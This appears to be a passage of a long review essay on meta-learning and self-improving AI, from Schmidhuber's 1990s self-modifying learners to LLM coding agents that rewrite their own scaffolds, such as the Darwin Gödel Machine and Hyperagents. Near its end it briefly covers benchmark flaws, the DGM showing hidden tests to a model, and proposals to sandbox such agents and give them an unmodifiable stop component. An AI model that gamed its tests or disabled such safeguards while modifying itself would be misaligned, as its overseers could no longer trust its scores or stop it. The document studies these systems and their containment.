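In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber reports that this learned algorithm was faster than backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients for training a network, on quadratic functions. The network had trained on functions of that kind, while backpropagation starts without that bias and works for far more problems.

Interest grew quickly in 2016 and 2017, when several groups applied similar methods to image recognition and reinforcement learning. In a typical test, a network is given a few labelled pictures from each of five classes and then has to classify a new picture. Each test uses a new selection of classes and assigns the labels at random, so the network cannot memorise that a certain label means "dog" and has to learn what each label means from the examples.

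The best-known method from this period is MAML, by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine. Peng (2020), in *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning*, calls it the most popular of the gradient-based methods. MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which ordinary gradient descent learns quickly. For each task, it takes a step

$$\phi = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

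where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the task's training examples and $\nabla$ is its gradient. It then measures the error of the new weights $\phi$ on other examples from the same task, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that error across many tasks.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which should be 0 in one task and 10 in another, and the error is the squared distance from the right value. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a gradient step covers half the distance. After one step from 0, the model is still right in the first task and reaches 5 in the second, for an average error of 12.5. After one step from 5, it reaches 2.5 or 7.5, for an average error of 6.25. MAML therefore sets the starting weight to 5, which is wrong for both tasks but gives the lowest average error after one step.

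### Many episodes instead of one life

Neither MAML nor the LSTM can change its outer optimiser, the gradient descent that improves the starting weights or the learned algorithm. In the 1994 learner, the instructions that change the policy are part of the policy, and only the success-story algorithm is outside it.

The two approaches also provide very different information about each change. A researcher using MAML can try the same starting weights on thousands of tasks, measure the error after learning each one, and calculate how to adjust every weight to reduce that error. The 1994 learner makes a batch of changes once, in circumstances that may never return, and observes only whether reward came faster afterward.

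This makes gradient-based meta-learning far more efficient, but somebody has to supply a large collection of similar tasks and restart the learner for each one. The outer optimiser also normally stops when training ends. If the learner later meets tasks unlike those it trained on, it can still apply its learned method but can no longer improve it.

Language models made this kind of learning familiar as "in-context learning", where a model learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) point out in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* that this is the same basic idea that Cotter, Conwell and Hochreiter had pursued.

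### Self-referential networks since 2022

In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's 1993 network. They found "few if any practical studies" of such designs since the 1990s. The 1993 network addressed its weights one at a time, while the new version changes a whole weight matrix in one step.

At each step $t$, the matrix $W$ turns its input into an output for the task, two patterns called a key $k$ and a query $q$, and a number $\beta$ that sets the size of the change. In simplified form, the update is

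$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta)\,(v - \bar v)\otimes\phi(k)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the matrix's current response to the key, $v$ is its response to the query, $\sigma$ keeps the step size between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ turns the key into positive numbers that add up to 1. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other to produce a matrix of changes. In the simplest case, the key picks out one column of $W$. If an entry in that column is 2, the corresponding entry of $v$ is 6 and the step size is 0.5, the entry in $W$ becomes 4. Since $W$ also produces the key, the query and the step size, each change to $W$ can affect how it changes itself later.

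As in 1993, gradient descent trains only the starting values of $W$, and $W$ returns to those values at the start of each episode.

Irie and colleagues trained the network on six video games at once, for a total of 300 million steps, and tested it on unseen levels. These are the normalised scores, multiplied by 100:

| Network | Test score |
|---|---|
| Self-referential | 20.0 |
| Fixed network that changes another network's weights | 18.6 |
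| No memory | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 15.7 |
| Self-referential design with self-modification switched off | 15.3 |

Switching off self-modification barely changed the number of trainable weights, so size does not explain the drop from 20.0 to 15.3. The network also scored only 16.1 when the team repeatedly reset its changes during an episode, which suggests that it benefited from changes that built up over time.

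The table's second row, DeltaNet, matters more for the question of learning to learn. DeltaNet also changes weights while it plays, but a separate set of fixed weights determines the changes. This makes it close to the control that the 1990s experiments lacked. The self-referential network beat DeltaNet by 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of either score. The games are therefore good evidence that changing weights during play helps, but only weak evidence that it also helps to let a network change how it changes them.

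The image tests were similarly mixed. With five examples per class, the self-referential network classified 61.4% of pictures correctly on one standard test, compared with 62.7% for DeltaNet and 63.1% for MAML. When the task switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, it scored 53.3% on the photographs, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet. A network that can adjust how it adapts should do better after such a switch, but the difference is small.

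In their 2023 paper, Irie and colleagues addressed catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained self-referential networks on pairs of tasks, A followed by B. When the training objective rewarded only learning each task as it came, accuracy on A fell to about 20% after the network learned B, which is chance level for five classes. They then added a term that rewarded the network for still solving A at the end, and the forgetting largely disappeared. The network could rewrite its weights in both cases, but it learned to preserve old knowledge only when the objective rewarded doing so.

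After further training on sequences of five tasks, the network scored 84.5% on one version of a standard handwritten-digit test. The best method it was compared with scored 73.6%, and none of the methods stored old examples to practice on later. But on a simplified series of photograph tasks, the network scored only 68.3%, while leading methods scored 84% to 87% on the full, harder version. It also had trouble with some kinds of images even when it learned them separately. The team concluded that the network would need training on more varied data.

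### Doing without the outer optimiser

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to remove the outer gradient descent. They first showed that self-reference adds nothing in principle if someone trains the starting values anyway. A large enough recurrent network with fixed weights can store a self-modifying network's weights in its memory, carry out the same calculations, and update the stored weights after each step. It can therefore produce the same behaviour, though it may be harder to train.

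A network that can change all its own weights becomes useful again when there is no outer optimiser to set the fixed ones. Kirsch and Schmidhuber start with random weights and let the network modify itself as it acts. They save the resulting versions, run those with a higher average reward more often, and add the new version from each run to the collection.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the self-modifying network with hill climbing, which selects the best version in the same way but creates new ones by adding random noise to the weights. In a game with two levers, where one always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0, both methods found the right lever equally well, after about 40 changes. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. They take this as a sign that selection favoured good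 ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour.

This is a better test than any in the 1990s papers, because it keeps the selection process and replaces the source of the changes. But the network's own updates alter many weights in a coordinated way, and the noise does not. A random self-modifying network might therefore make more useful changes than noise does from the start, without ever learning to make better ones. The results also come from only five runs on very small tasks. A stronger control would take each update from the original random network and apply it to the current version.

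Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that their selection rule might itself count as a minimal outer optimiser. Like the success-story algorithm, it is a fixed rule that determines what survives but not which changes to try.

| Learner | How its learning method improves | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 learner | It changes its own instruction probabilities | Reward rate in one life |
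| LSTM of 2001 and MAML | Gradient descent changes the starting weights or learned algorithm | Error over many tasks |
| Irie and colleagues' networks | Gradient descent sets the starting weights, and the network changes them during an episode | Error or reward over many episodes |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network | It changes its own weights | Average reward of many saved versions |

### Why few researchers continued the 1990s work

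The cost of computing was one obstacle. Schmidhuber writes that computing was 100,000 times more expensive at the time of the original experiments than in 2020. This helps explain why the first experiments were so small, but not why hardly anyone repeated them once they had become almost free.

The design was also hard to scale. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that the success-story algorithm keeps a single history of changes, which may make poor use of parallel hardware and slow down exploration. The video-game experiments of 2022 trained one network on 48 copies of the games running at once. A learner with a single history cannot divide it among 48 processors. A researcher could run 48 separate learners, but each would have to make its own discoveries.

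*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* had already identified another difficulty, the long sequences of simple instructions the learner needs just to recognise its surroundings. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls self-modifying policies "a very ambitious form of meta-learning" and describes it as unfortunate that nobody has scaled them up to modern deep networks. The maze study did combine such a policy with a deep network, but only on small mazes.

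Schmidhuber, the person best placed to improve the 1990s learners, also turned to a different design. The success-story algorithm could not guarantee optimal self-improvements, and he says that this led him to the Gödel machine, which uses proof instead of measurement to justify changes to itself.

Other reasons are more speculative. The 1997 paper contained no guarantee of how fast a system would improve, and the experiments did not isolate the benefit of self-modification, so other researchers had little reason to expect that the extra difficulty would be worthwhile. Gradient-based methods soon had standard image tests on which anyone could compare results. Networks with memory could also learn new methods without any instruction for changing their weights. Together these reasons seem a sufficient explanation, and for the years after 2016 they are probably a better one than computing costs.

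Researchers still cite the 1990s papers on incremental self-improvement, but they have rarely built on the original learner. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, lists at least four papers from the series in its references.

### Who was first

In his slides, Schmidhuber describes his 1987 thesis as the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He places it after the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about machines that design better machines, which he calls informal. The thesis supports part of this claim, since it proposes meta-evolution and PSALMs. Peng also credits it with the first proposal of meta-learning.

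The main rival is Eurisko, which Lenat described in print four years earlier. Schmidhuber distinguishes the two by calling Lenat's program a "human-assisted self-improver", and *Goedel Machines* adds "non-autonomous". Lenat's part in the fleet victories supports this description. But Eurisko wrote rules that changed how it searched, while the thesis experiments produced no clear case of self-reference. If "concrete" means that a program existed and changed its own methods, Eurisko came first.

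Schmidhuber's definition of true meta-learning also counts against the 1987 date, because it requires a framework that ensures that only useful changes survive. He acknowledged in 1994 that the thesis had no convincing method for this, so the 1994 learner fits his definition better than the thesis does. It would be fair to say that the thesis was a very early, and perhaps the first, detailed proposal for a program that improves its learning methods at every level without human help.

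Histories that use a broader definition start with other work. The psychologist Harry Harlow wrote about "learning to learn" in 1949, after finding that monkeys solved new choice problems faster once they had practised on many similar ones. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice posed the problem of choosing the best algorithm for a task, and in 1986 Paul Utgoff published a method for shifting a learner's inductive bias. For meta-learning with sequences of examples, even Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues start with Cotter and Conwell in 1990. These histories trace different ideas, so they conflict less than they seem to.

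The dispute is part of a wider argument about credit in AI. In *Five Months in Munich*, a 2026 newsletter article written with AI assistance, akmaier discusses Schmidhuber's essay on his group's work in 1991 and endorses his rule that inventors should get credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it. The rule works well for Schmidhuber's 1991 fast-weight networks, in which one network sets the weights of another. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that one version performs the same core calculation as linear Transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind most language models. The rule is harder to apply to recursive self-improvement, because no similar equivalence connects the 1987 thesis to a later working system.

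### How later accounts changed the method

Peng praises the 1990s work but misdescribes it. He writes in his survey that the learner generates candidate changes "using GP (Genetic Programming)" and checks whether they speed up reward. In the original work, the policy generates the changes through its own instructions. Schmidhuber called them "self-generated probability modifications" in 2002, and a 1995 workshop paper on the method was titled *Beyond "Genetic Programming"*. The mistake may come from the 1987 thesis, which did use genetic programming and which Peng discusses at length.

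The difference is essential because a learner whose changes all came from a fixed genetic algorithm could not learn to propose better ones. The Lugano group never ran a control experiment with a learner like this. Peng also argues that genetic programming makes the learner stable because it evolves slowly, but the method has no genetic programming component.

The survey calls a self-modifying policy with the success-story algorithm "a computationally stable Gödel machine", although this 1990s learner does not prove anything about the changes it makes to itself. The survey's claim that Gödel machines never get trapped in a local optimum therefore does not apply to it.

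*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes a smaller error in saying that the algorithm keeps improvements that "maximize" long-term average reward. A learner can meet the success-story criterion and still earn far less than the best possible policy would.

Some of the overstatement comes from Schmidhuber, who wrote in 2020 that the algorithm forces policies to find "better and better self-modification algorithms that continually improve reward intake per time". The 1997 paper was more cautious on both points, which the original experiments left open.

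## Language-model agents that edit their own code

The learners of the 1990s had to assemble every procedure from very simple instructions. Language models make this much easier because they have learned from human code what a sensible change to a program looks like. Since about 2024, several groups have used them to build programs that rewrite themselves, and some have named the results after the Gödel machine. All of these systems try a rewrite and measure the score, rather than proving that the rewrite is useful as a Gödel machine would, so they work more like the success-story algorithm (SSA).

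A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that writes its prompts, stores its notes and gives it tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, sorts self-improving agents by which part changes. Some methods update the model's weights using examples the model generates, its judgements of its own output, or experience in real or simulated environments. Other methods change the scaffold's prompts, memory, tools or entire program, guided by scores or written comments on what went wrong. The survey describes weight changes as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. The agents in this section change only their scaffolds.

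The survey argues that systems like those of the 1990s could not grow because they had to search a vast space of low-level code or network weights. The number of changes each kind of system made supports this. The learner that computed five functions in 1997 changed its probabilities about 500,000 times, while the best-known of the new systems made 80 changes in a run. About half of those changes produced a working program.

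### From the Self-Taught Optimizer to whole codebases

Wang and colleagues name the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Gödel Agent, both from 2024, as the first experiments with agents that modify their own scaffolds. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, Eric Zelikman and colleagues used one program to generate others and updated it according to how well those programs performed. Xunjian Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent solves tasks and modifies itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as the first self-referential framework for language-model agents to be inspired by the Gödel machine.

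In 2025, two groups built agents that modify their own complete codebases. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best agent so far always writes the next version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can also return to weaker versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) followed later that year and uses much of the DGM's code. The table compares the DGM and HGM with the 1994 learner.

| | 1994 learner | DGM | HGM |
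|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Instruction probabilities | The scaffold's Python code | The scaffold's Python code |
| What proposes a change | The learner's own instructions | A separate model diagnoses a failure, and the agent writes the code | The same two steps |
| What judges it | Reward per time step in one life | The new agent's score on coding tasks | The scores of the new agent and all its descendants |
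| What happens to failures | SSA restores the old probabilities | Agents that can no longer edit code drop out, and weak ones stay in an archive | Weak lines stay in the tree but get fewer tests and children |
| What stays fixed | The instructions and SSA | The language models, the diagnosis step, the search rules and the tests | The language models, the search rules and the tests |

In the 1994 learner, the same table of probabilities determines both what to change and how. The DGM separates these decisions. An agent can improve its code-writing tools, which its descendants then use to edit themselves, but it can't alter the procedure that decides what those descendants should work on. It also can't alter the language model, which does most of the reasoning. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore counts the DGM's calls to its language model among the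 resources available to the agent, separately from the code that changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model usually reads the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
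3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and usually gets about 50 more tasks. On the harder benchmark, the most promising agents get another 140.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its weight in the draw is

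$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, and two childless agents that solve 40% and 20%. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the system picks them 24%, 65% and 11% of the time. The second-best agent is now the most likely parent because the best has already had four chances to produce something better. Every agent in the archive always keeps some chance of being picked, as every instruction did in the 1994 table.

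Zhang, Hu and their team tested their agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its fix passes tests it has not seen. Polyglot consists of smaller programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the original agent scored 14.2%. The drop illustrates that when the best of many agents is picked on a small sample, its score is usually partly due to luck.

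The agents made changes that a programmer would recognise, such as adding the ability to view files by line and to replace a single passage instead of an entire file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model select the best. The higher scores come partly from the extra computation this uses on each task.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench Verified solved 59.5% of that benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot barely outperformed the original on that benchmark when run with other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of its earlier gain therefore seems to have depended on o3-mini, the model it used to solve tasks during development.

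### Switching off parts of the machine

The DGM experiments include something close to the control that the 1990s experiments lacked. In one version, the original agent wrote every change, so the agents improved at coding tasks while the agent editing them stayed the same. Two other versions changed how the search chose which agent to build on. One always used the latest working agent, and the other always used the best.

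| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that discarded every such agent would have lost that line. SSA is greedy in the same way. The DGM can avoid this loss because storing a weak agent takes almost no resources, while a learner with a single life has to act on any weak policy it keeps.

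Self-editing also appears to add about ten points on each benchmark. But Zhang and colleagues gave each version the same number of attempts rather than the same budget. They estimate that a SWE-bench run of the full DGM cost $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. They report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The advantage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

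### Whether failures steer the changes

The gap between the two editors might mean that better agents make better changes, or it might have a less interesting explanation. The DGM's public logs made it possible to check. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, October 2026) examined whether a change is especially likely to fix the failure that prompted it.

The method relies on the DGM picking this failure at random. Suppose a parent fails 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the failure that o1 read had no influence on the result, it would have a 10% chance of being among the 4. Adding up these chances over many changes gives the number of such repairs expected by chance.

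He found 145 suitable changes in six runs, including the runs with the fixed editor and without an archive. In 12 cases (8.3%), the child solved the task that had prompted the change, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points.

Reading the failures may still have been useful. The DGM instructs o1 to propose general improvements, and a change that helped equally with every failure would show no special effect on the one o1 had read. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three quite different failures with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. But if the details of a failure usually shaped the change in a useful way, the change should have helped somewhat more with that failure than with others.

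Individual changes were also less impressive than the overall progress suggests. A typical change in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In simulated runs where changes had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones, the median best score was 51% for the full DGM, 44% for the fixed editor and 24% without an archive, close to the actual 50%, 39% and 23%. The simulations took the amount of variation from the real runs, so this is not an independent prediction. They still show that trying many changes and building on the better ones could have produced the whole rise.

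Better agents did not make changes that improved the score more. The main difference between agents that edited themselves and the original agent was how often they produced a working program, which was 49% of the time for the self-editing agents and 33% for the original. Over the SWE-bench run, the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%, while the original agent's rate fell from 42% to 23%, presumably because the code became less like the code it was good at editing.

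This rise is a modest sign of learning to learn, though the agents may just have acquired code that is harder to break. It also makes the fixed editor's success harder to interpret as a control, because that editor got worse at editing during the run. As in the 1990s, selection among changes explains more of the progress than improvement in the changes themselves. The changes are no longer blind, however, because a language model writes all of them.

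He also ran controlled experiments in which small models revised their own written instructions after seeing a question they had failed and its correct answer. Qwen3-4B's revisions fixed that question 52% of the time and its other failures 27% of the time, so feedback can influence which questions a revision fixes. But the revisions lowered the model's overall score by 19 points on average, because more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Many revisions had rewritten a line about the length and format of answers.

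The result was different when He planted errors in the instructions, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then raised the score by 5.4 points, because removing one bad rule fixed many answers. In a second experiment, He compared showing a model its own failure on a question with showing it a failure on a similar question. Showing the model its own failure fixed the question 20 percentage points more often for Qwen3-4B and 7 points more often for Phi-4-mini, though the 7-point difference could be due to chance. On new questions, the models improved mainly where many failures shared a cause the models could repair.

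These models are far smaller than those behind current coding agents, and the DGM logs come from 2024 models. A stronger model might well write more targeted changes. Anyone who builds such a system can now measure whether it does, as long as the system picks failures at random and records results for each task.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent with a high score is a good starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues tested this in their work on the HGM by comparing the measure each system used to choose parents with the best score an agent's descendants later reached. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a high-scoring agent was often a mediocre starting point.

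They therefore define an agent's potential as the expected score of the best agent in its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search and $U$ is the score on the tasks, then

$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Nobody can calculate it during the search, because most of the descendants do not exist yet. The HGM instead uses the results so far:

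$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the whole clade}}{\text{tasks tried by the whole clade}}$$

Suppose agent A solved 8 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 55 of 100, while agent B solved 12 of 20 and its descendants solved 30 of 100. B is the better programmer, but the HGM's estimate combines each agent's results with those of its descendants, giving 63/120, or 53%, for A and 42/120, or 35%, for B. The HGM is therefore more likely to modify A.

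It makes this choice partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution around the estimate, then modifies the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when a clade has few results, so a new agent sometimes gets the highest number, and it narrows as results accumulate and the budget runs out.

The HGM also separates making agents from testing them. It makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise it runs a single test, usually of an agent that is doing well, so a new agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops using the budget.

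The estimate averages test results across the clade, although the definition is based on the best descendant. Suppose one clade has three agents that each solve 40% of their tasks, and another has two that solve 10% and one that solves 70%. With 20 tests per agent, the estimates are 40% and 30%, so the clade with the best agent ranks lower. But if the strong agent's early results lead the HGM to test it a total of 100 times, the estimate for its clade rises to 74/140, or 53%.

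With this measure, the correlation with later success rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Estimates based on more tests count for more in these figures. Without that weighting, the HGM's correlation on SWE-bench Verified is 0.51, a much smaller lead over the DGM (0.41) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (0.44).

The gains in performance are also smaller than the correlations suggest. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three systems started from an agent that solved 40%. The HGM reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0%. The HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks, too few to establish which finds better agents. Its reduction in computation is more convincing. The HGM used 517 processor hours and the DGM 1,231, although part of the difference comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

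Wang and colleagues describe their best agent as "human-level". They developed it on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then tested it on the 207 tasks in SWE-bench Lite that are not in Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of these, up from 34.8% for the agent it started from. The best human-designed agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 39.6%, or one task fewer, so "human-level" is fair if it means a tie with that agent.

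### How much of the Gödel machine remains

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine would. Their proof makes several assumptions that Schmidhuber's original design does not: only the final agent's score counts, the system can repeat every test under the same conditions, each modification uses one unit of the budget, and finding proofs uses none of it.

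These assumptions remove most of what made the problem hard for a learner with a single life. Reward lost during the search and time spent finding a proof no longer matter. The theorem also concerns the true CMP, which the HGM can only estimate. The theorem is a good argument for judging agents by their descendants, but it does not guarantee that any particular rewrite is useful.

### Crediting a change with later changes

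Like the HGM, SSA credits a change with what later changes achieve, because the early change may have made them possible.

The HGM can assign this credit more precisely than SSA because it has a tree rather than a single history. It credits an agent only with the results of programs built on that agent's code. It runs each test in a fresh copy of the same environment, so better results can't come from the environment becoming more generous. It can also directly compare two children of the same parent that start separate lines.

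Within one line of descent, the HGM has the same difficulty assigning credit as SSA. If an agent makes a useless change and its child then makes an excellent one, the useless change gets credit for the success, and so does every change before it. The original agent gets credit for the whole tree, whatever its own merits.

An agent with no children is harder to evaluate. Its clade contains only itself, so the HGM has to use the agent's own score, as the DGM does. If a change makes an agent worse at first but would help its descendants, the benefit can appear only if the HGM modifies that agent despite its low score. The random draw occasionally selects such an agent.

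The two systems also use the credit differently. SSA uses it to decide whether to keep a change, and a wrong decision lowers the learner's reward from then on. The HGM uses it only to decide where to search next. If it passes over a promising agent, that agent stays in the tree and the HGM can return to it.

### Flaws in the tests

Both groups relied on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked to make sure every task was solvable. OpenAI published it in 2024 and released an audit of it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set.

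The rise from 20% to 50% cannot come from memorisation alone, since the first and last agents used the same model. But better tools and repeated attempts might help the model reproduce a memorised fix. Faulty tests are a different problem, because they reward an agent for guessing what the test writer expected. The DGM also showed the hidden tests to o1, although Zhang and colleagues looked through the changes and found no sign that agents were memorising answers.

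The best evidence that the gains aren't purely artificial is that agents also improved on other tasks. The DGM agent developed on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. Wang and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent problems, to address the concern about training data. The agent solved 27.0% of the smaller version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. A comparison with their own starting agent on the same problems would be better evidence of self-improvement.

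The survey from Schmidhuber's group considers the reliability of such judgements a lasting problem for the field. It argues that modern agents, like Eurisko before them, need robust signals and checks of their own to keep improving without a person. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a system that optimises for it may become less safe with each generation, and its code may become too complicated for people to follow. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits. They also suggest giving a future system a part that it cannot modify and that can stop the rest, like the layer of code that Lenat protected in Eurisko.

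### When self-modification prevents learning

Even a flawless test has a limited number of tasks, and an agent that keeps modifying itself to pass them may stop learning anything general. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out exactly when a learner is no longer guaranteed to generalize.

They use a standard definition of learnability. A family of prediction rules is learnable if, given enough examples, a learner will almost certainly find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. A family is learnable only if its capacity is limited. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

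In their example, a learner separates points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ points, so with 20 examples and degree 19, the learner can fit the examples perfectly even if the labels are random. If the learner may raise the degree whenever that improves the fit, each change raises its score on the examples, but the final perfect score doesn't show how well it will classify new points.

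Under the theorem, the guarantee holds if and only if the capacity of the whole set of rules that a learner could reach by modifying itself stays below some fixed limit. Requiring proofs does not help by itself. The learner in the theorem makes a change only after proving that it raises its immediate utility, but that utility may depend on the examples it has already seen. A Gödel machine would prove the stronger claim that the change raises its expected reward over the rest of its life.

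The three propose a rule with two conditions. A change must reduce the error on separate validation examples by a set margin, and the new family of rules must stay below a capacity limit that depends on the number of training examples. If the margin is 2 percentage points and the limit is degree 10, a change that cuts the error from 20% to 17% is acceptable at degree 8 but not at degree 12.

The result is sound but hard to apply to coding agents. It assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source and that the validation examples are separate, but the DGM repeatedly uses the same few tasks to choose among its agents. Python can also express any program, so only the length of the code could limit capacity, and a limit of many thousands of bits gives no useful guarantee with only 60 tasks. An agent may still do well on new tasks, since the theorem covers the worst possible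 source of examples, but this has to be tested, as it was for the DGM agent on Polyglot.

### Making the improvement step editable

The DGM can improve at improving itself only because its task and its method of self-modification are both programming. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code. The fixed diagnosis step also limits the DGM, since no agent can change how o1 chooses what to work on.

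*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies the program, including itself. At the start, the second part receives little more than the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and it may change anything in the code. The system keeps the archive and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with the Gödel Agent because both can edit their own procedure for making changes. Work has also continued on the more closely related coding agents, including the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

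On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, although their method of improvement was not designed for coding. They did better than the DGM at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for robots. They also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance, both of which help them make further changes.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the kind of experiment that could have settled the question in the 1990s. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper reviews and robots and had them grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which was a new task for them. The experienced hyperagents were still good at producing improved agents for this task. Almost all the benefit came from the part that modifies the program, rather than the part that had learned to solve the old tasks. This is much more direct evidence of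 learning to learn than a growing stack of surviving changes, because the old method of improvement still helped even though the old solutions were of little use.

The hyperagents learned to keep a memory and a record of their results, ordinary features that a programmer could have given them at the outset. Each of these may help only once. Improvements from one setting did continue to build up in another, but the language model, the tests and the range of tasks stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". To establish acceleration, they would have to show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner or turn out larger.

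## The 1990s systems and the argument for an intelligence explosion

A forecast much older than any of these programs holds that machines able to improve themselves will do so faster and faster until they far surpass people. Zhang and colleagues did not claim this acceleration for their hyperagents. People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean both this acceleration and methods by which a program changes how it learns. But a program might rewrite its learning method for years and gain very little, and AI might advance explosively even if no program changed its own code, because each system could help people build the next.

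### One name for several things

According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some writers apply the term to any case in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that no longer needs people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions.

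A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, offers a simpler division. In the "easy" version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the "hard" version, a system creates a new version of itself that has the same memories and goals but differs in more than the values of its weights.

The 1994 learner fits neither version. It changed itself without a separate researcher, but only by changing numbers in a table, so strictly speaking it fails the "hard" test. Those numbers determined which programs it ran, including the programs that changed the numbers, so the test is probably too narrow. AI companies are now working towards the easy version.

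### Good's argument and its missing step

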